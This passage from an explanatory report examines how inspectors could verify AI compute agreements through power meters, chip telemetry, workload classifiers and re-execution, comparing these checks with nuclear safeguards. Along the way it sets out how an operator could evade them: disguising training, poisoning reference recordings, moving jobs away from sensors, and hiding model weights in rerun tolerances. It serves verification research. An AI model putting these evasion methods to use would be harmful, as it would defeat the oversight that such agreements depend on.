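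A power reading doesn't give the efficiency directly, because a chip that is waiting for memory still draws power. Baker and colleagues list calculating a workload's best possible efficiency, and the power it should draw, among the unsolved research problems. Converting utilisation into power is imprecise even with the operator's own records. The formula that *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* uses can give a figure 15 to 45% above the measured average for training.

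### How much work a power reading could miss

An honest operator could declare the efficiency and let inspectors check it. The calculation is much weaker against a dishonest one, because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100. Most of this 25-fold spread came from the number format, since short, imprecise numbers need less energy than long ones. The values of the data changed the energy by a factor of nearly two. Where the data sat in the chip changed it by only about 4% in their test, though location could matter more for work that depends heavily on memory.

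They then asked how much undeclared computation an operator could run while keeping the power reading consistent with the declared work. If an operator declares 16-bit work that takes up 42% of an A100's capacity, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations a second. Each operation was measured to use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the declared work may need anywhere from 144 W to 287 W, and inspectors have to accept any figure in that range. The power that the chip draws apart from its calculations can vary by another 41 W. Up to 184 W could therefore go to undeclared work without raising the reading above what the declared work alone might produce.

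The hidden operations that use the least energy, those on 8-bit numbers, take about 0.51 picojoules each. 184 W would therefore power about 361 trillion of them a second, which the chip has just enough time left to perform. That is 116% of the chip's full capacity for 16-bit work, which is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

The 116% is an upper limit that assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat. In actual runs, the team hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity. The same share of the 10 MW cluster's capacity would be 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, more than the honest estimate for all the cluster's work.

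The limit would fall to 34% if inspectors could rerun the declared work on their own chips, measure its energy, and also knew the clock speed of the operator's chips. Faster settings use more energy per operation, so without the clock speed the limit stays at about 100%, and nobody can yet read that speed reliably from outside. The limit falls to about 6% if we also assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy as the small pieces of a real language model the team measured, and that the chip is never cold.

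All these figures come from one model of chip and from the chip's own energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues have no equivalent formula for a building full of chips, where the operator could also choose how to spread the declared work among them. A power record is therefore a reasonable way to confirm an honest declaration of how much work was done, but it is poor at exposing a false one.

### A rhythm at the building's meter

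It may be easier to tell what kind of work a cluster is doing than how much. When thousands of chips train one model together, they calculate at high power, then wait at lower power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. In published descriptions that Kimpson and colleagues use, power falls by about 30% during the exchange, so a cluster drawing 10 MW while it calculates would drop to 7 MW each time. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at random and the chips keep changing the batches they process.

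An ordinary electricity meter would miss these swings in power. If the cluster draws 10 MW for 0.65 seconds of every second and 7 MW for the other 0.35, a meter that averages over one second always shows 8.95 MW. The team found that, to detect them, a meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second.

The experiment used simulated power records, in which one large job used 90% of the computing power and eight smaller ones shared the rest. The rhythm of a training run drifts because one slow chip holds up all the others, so the program tracked the drift with a method borrowed from sonar. It detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of perfectly regular runs but only 59% once the timing drifted slightly. A day contains 288 five-minute periods,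 so a 1% rate would give about three false alarms a day at a single site.

The team also simulated operators who tried to disguise the rhythm. Most disguises barely worked. The most effective one escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day of monitoring, but in small trials it needed 93% more computation to train a model equally well. That would be a lot of extra computation for a large run, though trials with a model of 30 million parameters may not predict how much a model thousands of times larger would need.

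Other sources can produce a similar regular pattern. Large batches of document processing and some scientific programs may repeat the same steps at regular intervals. The power controls on a real A100 also produced a slow oscillation whenever its load varied. A grid operator may ask a data centre to install batteries that smooth its demand, which could flatten the signal even if nobody meant to hide it. Inspectors could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

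No one has yet tried this method on measurements from a real facility. The training half of the simulation follows published measurements, but the team made up the inference half based on how serving software works. Records that combine training and inference are scarce. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre that runs both on the same chips, using power profiles of training jobs from the MIT system and the pattern of inference requests from logs of Microsoft's Azure. The Azure logs contain no power measurements, so the model relies on separately published figures for the energy that language models use to answer requests.

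### Sorting workloads at the chip

Measurements on individual chips show that different programs leave visibly different power traces. *Minos* (2026) reports that on an AMD chip, language-model inference pushed power above the chip's rated limit throughout a run, while a scientific program stayed near idle power, about 170 W, apart from occasional bursts.

An early paper, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), invited researchers to classify AI training jobs that people had labelled by hand. Because all the labelled jobs were training jobs, the challenge did not test whether a program could distinguish training from inference.

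Rahman and Tajdari tested this with nine counters that any recent NVIDIA chip reports, read once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight accelerators. The jobs were 867 training runs, nearly half of them disguised, 352 inference runs and 185 of other kinds, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They analysed the records with a random forest, a program that builds hundreds of decision trees from labelled examples and combines their predictions.

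The program correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not training, but it labelled about 3% of the non-training stretches as training. At that 3% rate, checking every chip every 30 seconds in a cluster of 7,100 accelerators running only inference would produce more than 600,000 false alarms a day. Errors from the same job tend to occur together, so inspectors could dismiss many of them as a group, but they would have to judge the cluster as a whole rather than react to each chip.

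The program worked well on unfamiliar chips when it had learned from a varied collection. It classified over 99% correctly on each chip model after learning only from the other eight. But when it learned from a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

Unfamiliar disguises were harder to detect. The team left out one disguise at a time, trained the program on the rest and tested it on the one left out. It identified 95.2% on average, excluding disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program. For those, the rate was only 43 to 87%, but the program recognised all of them once it had trained on examples. It detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, a higher rate than for training on one chip. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the test servers had at most eight.

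Gargiulo and Kulp used their clamp-on coil to avoid depending on the chip's own telemetry. They recorded 930 five-second traces from a single NVIDIA H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, counting an idle chip as one. A random forest separated training, inference and everything else with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out because power dips briefly during the optimiser update, which moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic. The coil took ten million readings a second, but the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only one in 256.

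The researchers made 680 more traces in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested a program on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule after seeing which disguise had worked, and a determined operator could respond with a new disguise.

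### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

A classifier has to learn what forbidden work looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also considers starting from the permitted work instead. Inspectors would record the chips doing that work and later investigate anything that looks different, much as they do with a tank's reference signature.

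Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, all for a small model of 168 million parameters. The program learned only from recordings of this work and had no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds. For 47 of the 188, however, an alarm was already sounding when the episode began, so those detections are weaker evidence of how quickly the program notices something new.

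The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is impressive for one chip, but the same rate on 7,100 chips would mean about 800 false alarms an hour. Nearly all of the 8.8 hours was idle time, and less than half an hour was decode, too little to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms per chip per hour during real use.

The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the program flagged all prefill. When he left out idling, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the time the chip was declared idle. An inspector would notice these failures at once. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors make their recordings, the program may come to treat training as normal and fail to flag it afterwards, and the inspectors may not notice. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording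 and occasionally run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works. The known training has to resemble what a cheating operator might do, because a weakened program can still catch an obvious case.

Recordings also go out of date. A reference made from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. Making the reference from several days' recordings largely fixed this for decode over the five days of the experiment. Kimpson did not test what happens over months, or when an operator serves dozens of changing models and each needs its own recording.

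He also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguised workloads labelled every stretch of declared prefill as training. The version trained only on ordinary workloads mislabelled 2.4% of prefill as training, but it detected no training in one run where training and inference shared the chip. His equipment sampled and filtered the current differently from theirs, which may account for some of the failures. A classifier that works well in one laboratory could likewise give inspectors wrong answers at a site with different sensors and workloads.

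### What the proposals expect of these records

The idea of monitoring computation to check compliance with AI rules predates these experiments. Rahman and Tajdari cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal to do this for large-scale training. Later proposals relied more on people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes visits to data centres to count the chips, check their type and examine records of large training runs, and suggests that inspectors could stay at some sites permanently. Scher and Thiergart wrote that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them.

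Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for using power measurements. The operator would declare its work, and inspectors would rerun a sample of it on computers they trust. They would then estimate the cluster's total computation from power meters or similar sensors and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. A total above that amount would suggest undeclared work. Measurements by Kimpson, Baker and Graham show how large a surplus could go unnoticed. Baker is an author of both the plan and the measurements.

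The plan might need a sensor for every accelerator to give fairly precise estimates, and NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues think sensors outside the chips would suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, which would probably be an early one, since developers need less computation over time to reach a given level of ability.

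They regard workload classification as a supplement. A label such as "training" cannot show whether the model being trained is permitted or forbidden, and a treaty that allows some training would depend on telling the two apart. They also propose checks that do not depend on hardware, including whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which states could introduce sooner than new sensors.

Proposals that rely on the chips' own counters need protection against forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot alter the counters, that the chip signs its readings before sending them, and that nobody can replace the monitoring software with a version that reports everything as inference. Kimpson and colleagues write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant counters and verified monitoring software needed for this do not yet exist.

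## Where the comparison between tanks and computing clusters holds and where it fails

Baker and colleagues propose comparing a cluster's measured power with the power its declared work would need, much as inspectors use tank readings. But tank readings are useful at Rokkasho partly because the plant handles a material that cannot vanish, moves it through fixed pipes and repeats the same cycles, and because its operator has to admit inspectors. A computing cluster has only some of these features.

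### A quantity that has to add up

Liquid that leaves one tank has to reach another, stay in the pipe or go somewhere it should not. Inspectors can therefore measure the same liquid with two gauges and look for a difference. Computation cannot be checked this way, because an operation does not move to a second place where it could be measured again, and it leaves no stock to measure later.

Inspectors could still total chip-hours and energy. The example cluster of 7,100 accelerators has 5.1 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and an agreement could require the operator to account for all of them, including idle time. But two jobs can share the same chip-hour. Kimpson ran training as a second process on a chip that was already serving a model, using the spare capacity. A log of that hour could truthfully list the chip as serving users, even though it was also training.

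Energy is conserved, so inspectors can check the site meter against the rack meters or the heat removed by the cooling system. This check does not show how much energy each job used.

Nuclear inspectors already use thermal power monitors on large research reactors to detect undeclared operation, and Burr and colleagues list these monitors among the Agency's existing tools. The method suits reactors because every fission releases about the same amount of energy. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes very roughly 1 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so a 25 MW reactor would need about 320 days to make 8 kg. On the chip that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the energy per operation varied 25-fold, so a power record sets a much looser limit on what a cluster could have done.

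### Pipes and software

At Rokkasho, inspectors traced the critical pipes before workers closed the cells, and anyone who wanted a new route would have to build it. The cables in a cluster are fixed too, but software determines which chips work together. An operator can save a job, stop it and restart it on other chips, often within minutes. Inspectors could therefore learn little from a wiring plan about which chips were working together on a given day.

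The comparison works better at the edge of the building, where a limited number of cables go in and out. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre against its declared design, as the Agency does with plants, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms full of chips. They also suggest cameras to show whether anyone moves chips or tampers with the monitoring equipment.

Sealing one building constrains a developer less if the developer has several. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could split a large training job among smaller data centres that look harmless individually. They doubt that an agreement could safely exempt sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips. Monitoring devices built into computing hardware, the subject of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also provide no evidence about data centres that lack them. Tank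 gauges cannot reveal a secret plant either, but a secret reprocessing plant would need spent fuel and heavy shielding, which a small data centre does not need.

### Routine

A process tank fills, waits, mixes and empties in much the same way each time. Ehinger and Johnson ask operators to establish standard procedures that inspectors can check by pattern recognition. Reprocessing operators have their own reasons to keep to a routine, because the chemistry requires it and changes can be dangerous.

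Some computing is also repetitive. Kimpson recorded a chip generating text on four days, and his program flagged only 5 of 850 five-second stretches, each at the start of a run. Idle chips were less predictable. The program flagged 9% of idle time on one day and 0.1% the day before. A commercial operator may change its models and software every few days, and inspectors would need new recordings each time.

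Frequent recording would also give a dishonest operator more opportunities to interfere. Kimpson set his alarm threshold using recordings of about 28 minutes of declared work. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the program missed all of the training that was hardest to distinguish from serving, but still flagged more than 99.6% of the training that ran openly.

Kimpson proposes requiring the operator to declare every kind of work, so that any undeclared work automatically breaks the rules. A reprocessing plant could accept this because its process rarely changes, but an AI company that tries new software every day would probably find it a serious burden.

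### A goal quantity

The 8 kg goal gives nuclear inspectors a fixed target, so they can state how large a loss they want to detect and how soon, then calculate their chances of doing so. An agreement on AI would need a comparable number, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the former US reporting rule. However, Scher and Thiergart point out that as algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less computation.

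Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would then have to detect runs one-eighth as large to provide the same protection, and the clusters they monitor would probably be larger. At Rokkasho, throughput has grown but the significant quantity has not changed.

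An agreement could revise its threshold every year or forbid all undeclared training. The second option is simpler to state, but it requires inspectors to detect very small jobs.

### Checking afterwards

Plutonium remains available for measurement, so inspectors who doubt a figure can ask for another sample or wait until the operator cleans out the plant. At THORP, the lost solution was still on the cell floor at least eight months after the leak began.

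Computing leaves behind heat, which disperses, and whatever files the operator keeps. A training run also produces a model, but the operator can copy it to a few disks and delete the original. Gaps in the record therefore matter more for a cluster than for a tank. The levels in a tank before and after a gap usually show how much liquid has moved, but a cluster's power readings before and after a gap do not show what the chips did during it.

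Computing is in one way easier to check afterwards than fuel reprocessing, because anyone with the inputs, the model and the software can repeat a calculation, but nobody can repeat a batch of dissolved fuel. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to make operators keep the necessary records in a form they cannot secretly change later. Their method only helps with work that produced a record.

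### Declarations, instruments and secrets

The declaration "This cluster serves users" is too vague to test. JNFL declares amounts of plutonium in particular places at a particular time. A cluster operator would have to declare something similarly specific, such as which models ran, on which chips and for how long, and how much text the models produced.

Even with a good declaration, an alarm shows only that something differed from it. Kimpson's program also flagged training runs that discarded everything they learned, and it was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. He compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation, and this part of the comparison holds well.

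Inspectors might find it easier to use their own instruments at a cluster than at Rokkasho, where they own the gauges on only 12 of 92 vessels and even those depend on the operator's dip tubes. At a cluster, they could clamp their own meter around a power cable without using any of the operator's sensors. However, a power meter measures what inspectors want to know less directly than a tank gauge, which responds to the weight of the liquid. They would also need the chip's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might one day pick this up, because circuits radiate at the frequency at which they switch.

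Secrecy is a problem in both settings. According to Burr and colleagues, reprocessing operators have historically not let the Agency see all their process data because they were concerned about proprietary information. At Rokkasho, highly sensitive design documents stay at the plant under the seals of both the Agency and the state. The Agency also distinguishes three levels of remote data: whether the equipment is working, summaries such as the number of events, and the full readings. Cluster inspectors could similarly keep detailed power records on site.

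Companies would have good reason to resist very detailed monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the design of a neural network from a chip's magnetic emissions. A very fast current probe used to check a company's declaration could therefore also expose its secrets. A meter that takes two readings a second would probably reveal much less, but is still fast enough to pick up the rhythm of training. Checking the text that a cluster produces is more intrusive, because that text includes customers' messages.

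### A month of undeclared training

Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training, and the operator of the 10 MW cluster declares that all 7,100 accelerators are serving users. For 30 days, the operator secretly trains a model on 710 of them. At 35% efficiency, the job performs about 6.4 × 10²³ operations. This is 0.6% of 10²⁶, so an agreement that limited only runs above 10²⁶ operations would not restrict it.

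The table is based on the assumptions that training draws 20% more power than the serving it replaces and that training power falls by 30% each time the chips exchange results.

| Signal | Effect of the hidden job | Would inspectors notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Site energy for the month | Up about 2% | Probably not, because user demand varies more |
| Rhythm at the site meter | A swing of 0.3 MW in 10 MW, about once a second | Unknown for a job this small |
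| Rack power | A swing of about 30% in racks used only for training | Probably, unless the operator spreads the job over many racks |
| Current into one chip | A different pattern from recorded serving | Very likely, if that chip has a sensor |
| Standard utilisation figure | Little or none | No |
| Traffic leaving the building | Fewer genuine answers to users | Only if they check the answers |

The rhythm in the site's power meter readings would be the easiest clue to collect. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector caught every run even when training used only 20% of the computing power. They did not test 10%, the hidden job's share, where the swing in power would be half as large. Their simulated innocent site also included the eight smaller jobs, which together used a tenth of the peak power, and they set the alarm threshold so that these would rarely trigger it. The hidden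 job would be as large as all eight combined. It might still stand out because it has a single rhythm, but the simulations don't show whether it would.

Sensors on individual chips would work better, and inspectors could put them on a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 10% of the chips were being used for training, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those chips. But an operator who knew where the sensors were could move the training to other chips, because only software determines the routes through a cluster. Inspectors would have to move the sensors without warning or put one on every chip.

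### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

The best second measure depends on how the operator accounts for the 710 chips. If it claims that they answered users' questions and invents the answers, inspectors could use re-execution. They would ask for a random sample of the declared questions and answers, run the questions through the declared model on computers they trust, and compare the results.

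Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that would prevent the operator from rewriting its records before such a check. It would sit on every data connection between the cluster and the outside world and work as follows:

1. The device replaces the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either. Where it needs random numbers, the operator and the inspectors each commit to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
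2. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short code that changes if the contents change, and in practice nobody can work backwards from it to the contents.
3. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is getting out.
4. The operator stores the full data. When inspectors pick a hash, the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work without showing the contents to the inspectors.

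If a share p of the records is false, k random checks have a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of finding at least one false record. If a tenth of the records are false, 44 checks give a 99% chance. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would find misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the cluster.

To pass these checks, the operator would have to run the declared model for every answer it claimed, leaving those chips little time for training. It could try to save time by resending stored answers, so the facility would also have to look for repeats.

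The operator could avoid the problem by saying that demand was low and declaring only the answers that the other 6,390 chips produced. Every sampled answer would then be genuine, and re-execution would find nothing wrong. Re-execution would still help inspectors estimate how much energy the declared work needed, so that they could check whether the cluster used more.

The leftover from a hidden job would be hard to see. A job running on a tenth of the chips at 35% efficiency would use 3.5% of the cluster's peak capacity. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the lowest limit they can set on hidden work is about 6%, and that a trusted on-site measurement of the power a chip draws apart from its calculations would reduce it to about 3%, barely below the size of this job. These figures are for single chips, so they are only a rough guide to a whole building.

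The inspectors' own chips would also have to closely resemble the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s matched to within 2 to 3% in the energy used per operation. If the inspectors' and operator's chips came from different makers, the limit with re-execution and a known clock speed could rise from 34% to about 54%.

If an operator claims less, inspectors would need evidence from the chips themselves. They could move electrical current sensors between chips without warning, or tap the links that chips use to exchange results during training. Cankaya and colleagues consider taps inside the cluster a useful addition and plan to describe them separately.

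Re-execution has practical problems too. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question because rounding on the chips varies with how requests are grouped. Models also choose words partly at random, which *DiFR* (2025) handles by using the same random numbers in the original run and the rerun. Its tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it.

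If the facility tolerates small differences, a cheating operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token, the unit of text that a model generates, could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, as they assume, an operator with 6,390 chips could smuggle out about 1.3 megabits a second. At that rate, a trained model of 1 terabyte would take about 72 days to smuggle out, and a 100-gigabyte model about a week. Operators could shrink this channel by making their software fully repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large model with little apparent loss of speed.

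Rerunning declared training would be harder. According to *OVIG* (2026), bit-for-bit replay is difficult in software optimised for training, and mathematical proofs that a training run took place still require too much computation for routine use on large models. The OVIG method instead compares gradients, the corrections calculated as a model learns, and accepts small numerical differences.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their complete device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is secure only if data cannot leave the building by another route, such as a hidden radio link.

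### The arguments for and against telemetry

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, makes the strongest case for using power records. It calls metering a "promising part of compute verification" because the operator does not control the meter and cannot easily disguise large-scale training. Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements on a single chip support the second point. Four ways of disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69%. A similar slowdown would reduce the month-long job above to between 2.0 and 4.6 × 10²³ operations.

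Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used only readings from the chips' own counters that can be collected without overhead. They argue that a monitor with more information should do at least as well, provided the readings are genuine.

The strongest case against relying on power comes from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, in which Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power limits hidden computation "only weakly on its own". Their method also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. An operator could skip some of that work and use the energy for something else, and the total would still look right. Power records therefore need to be combined with re-execution, or something equivalent, to be much use against a dishonest operator.

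The two papers are compatible, since one is about whether a large training run is present and the other is about how much computing took place. The hidden job in the example is an intermediate case, because it would take up a tenth of the cluster but is probably too small for the site meter to reveal reliably.

Re-execution also needs other checks alongside it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device would not catch secret computing whose useful result is short enough to leak out slowly, and they want separate checks on how busy the chips are. Scher and Thiergart still expect partial re-execution to remain useful when AI methods change, which seems less likely for a classifier trained on today's workloads. If inspectors could use only one measure, re-execution would probably be the better choice against false declarations, but it would not detect work that the operator left out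 of them.

### Agreements in force

As of December 2026, no agreement in force appears to give outside inspectors continuous power or utilisation records from AI clusters. The evidence is indirect. Researchers who design these checks write about such agreements as still to come. Cankaya and colleagues called them "potential" in June 2026, and on 24 November Kimpson wrote that agreements on AI computing "will need methods to verify how GPUs are used". A company could still have a private arrangement with a government.

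The European Union, Chinese and Californian laws that Cankaya and colleagues mention cover acceptable uses, transparency and testing. The former US reporting rule relied on developers' own statements. Inspectors at Rokkasho can install gauges, demand samples and question the operator because Japan has accepted safeguards by treaty. They had these rights before anyone designed the monitoring system.
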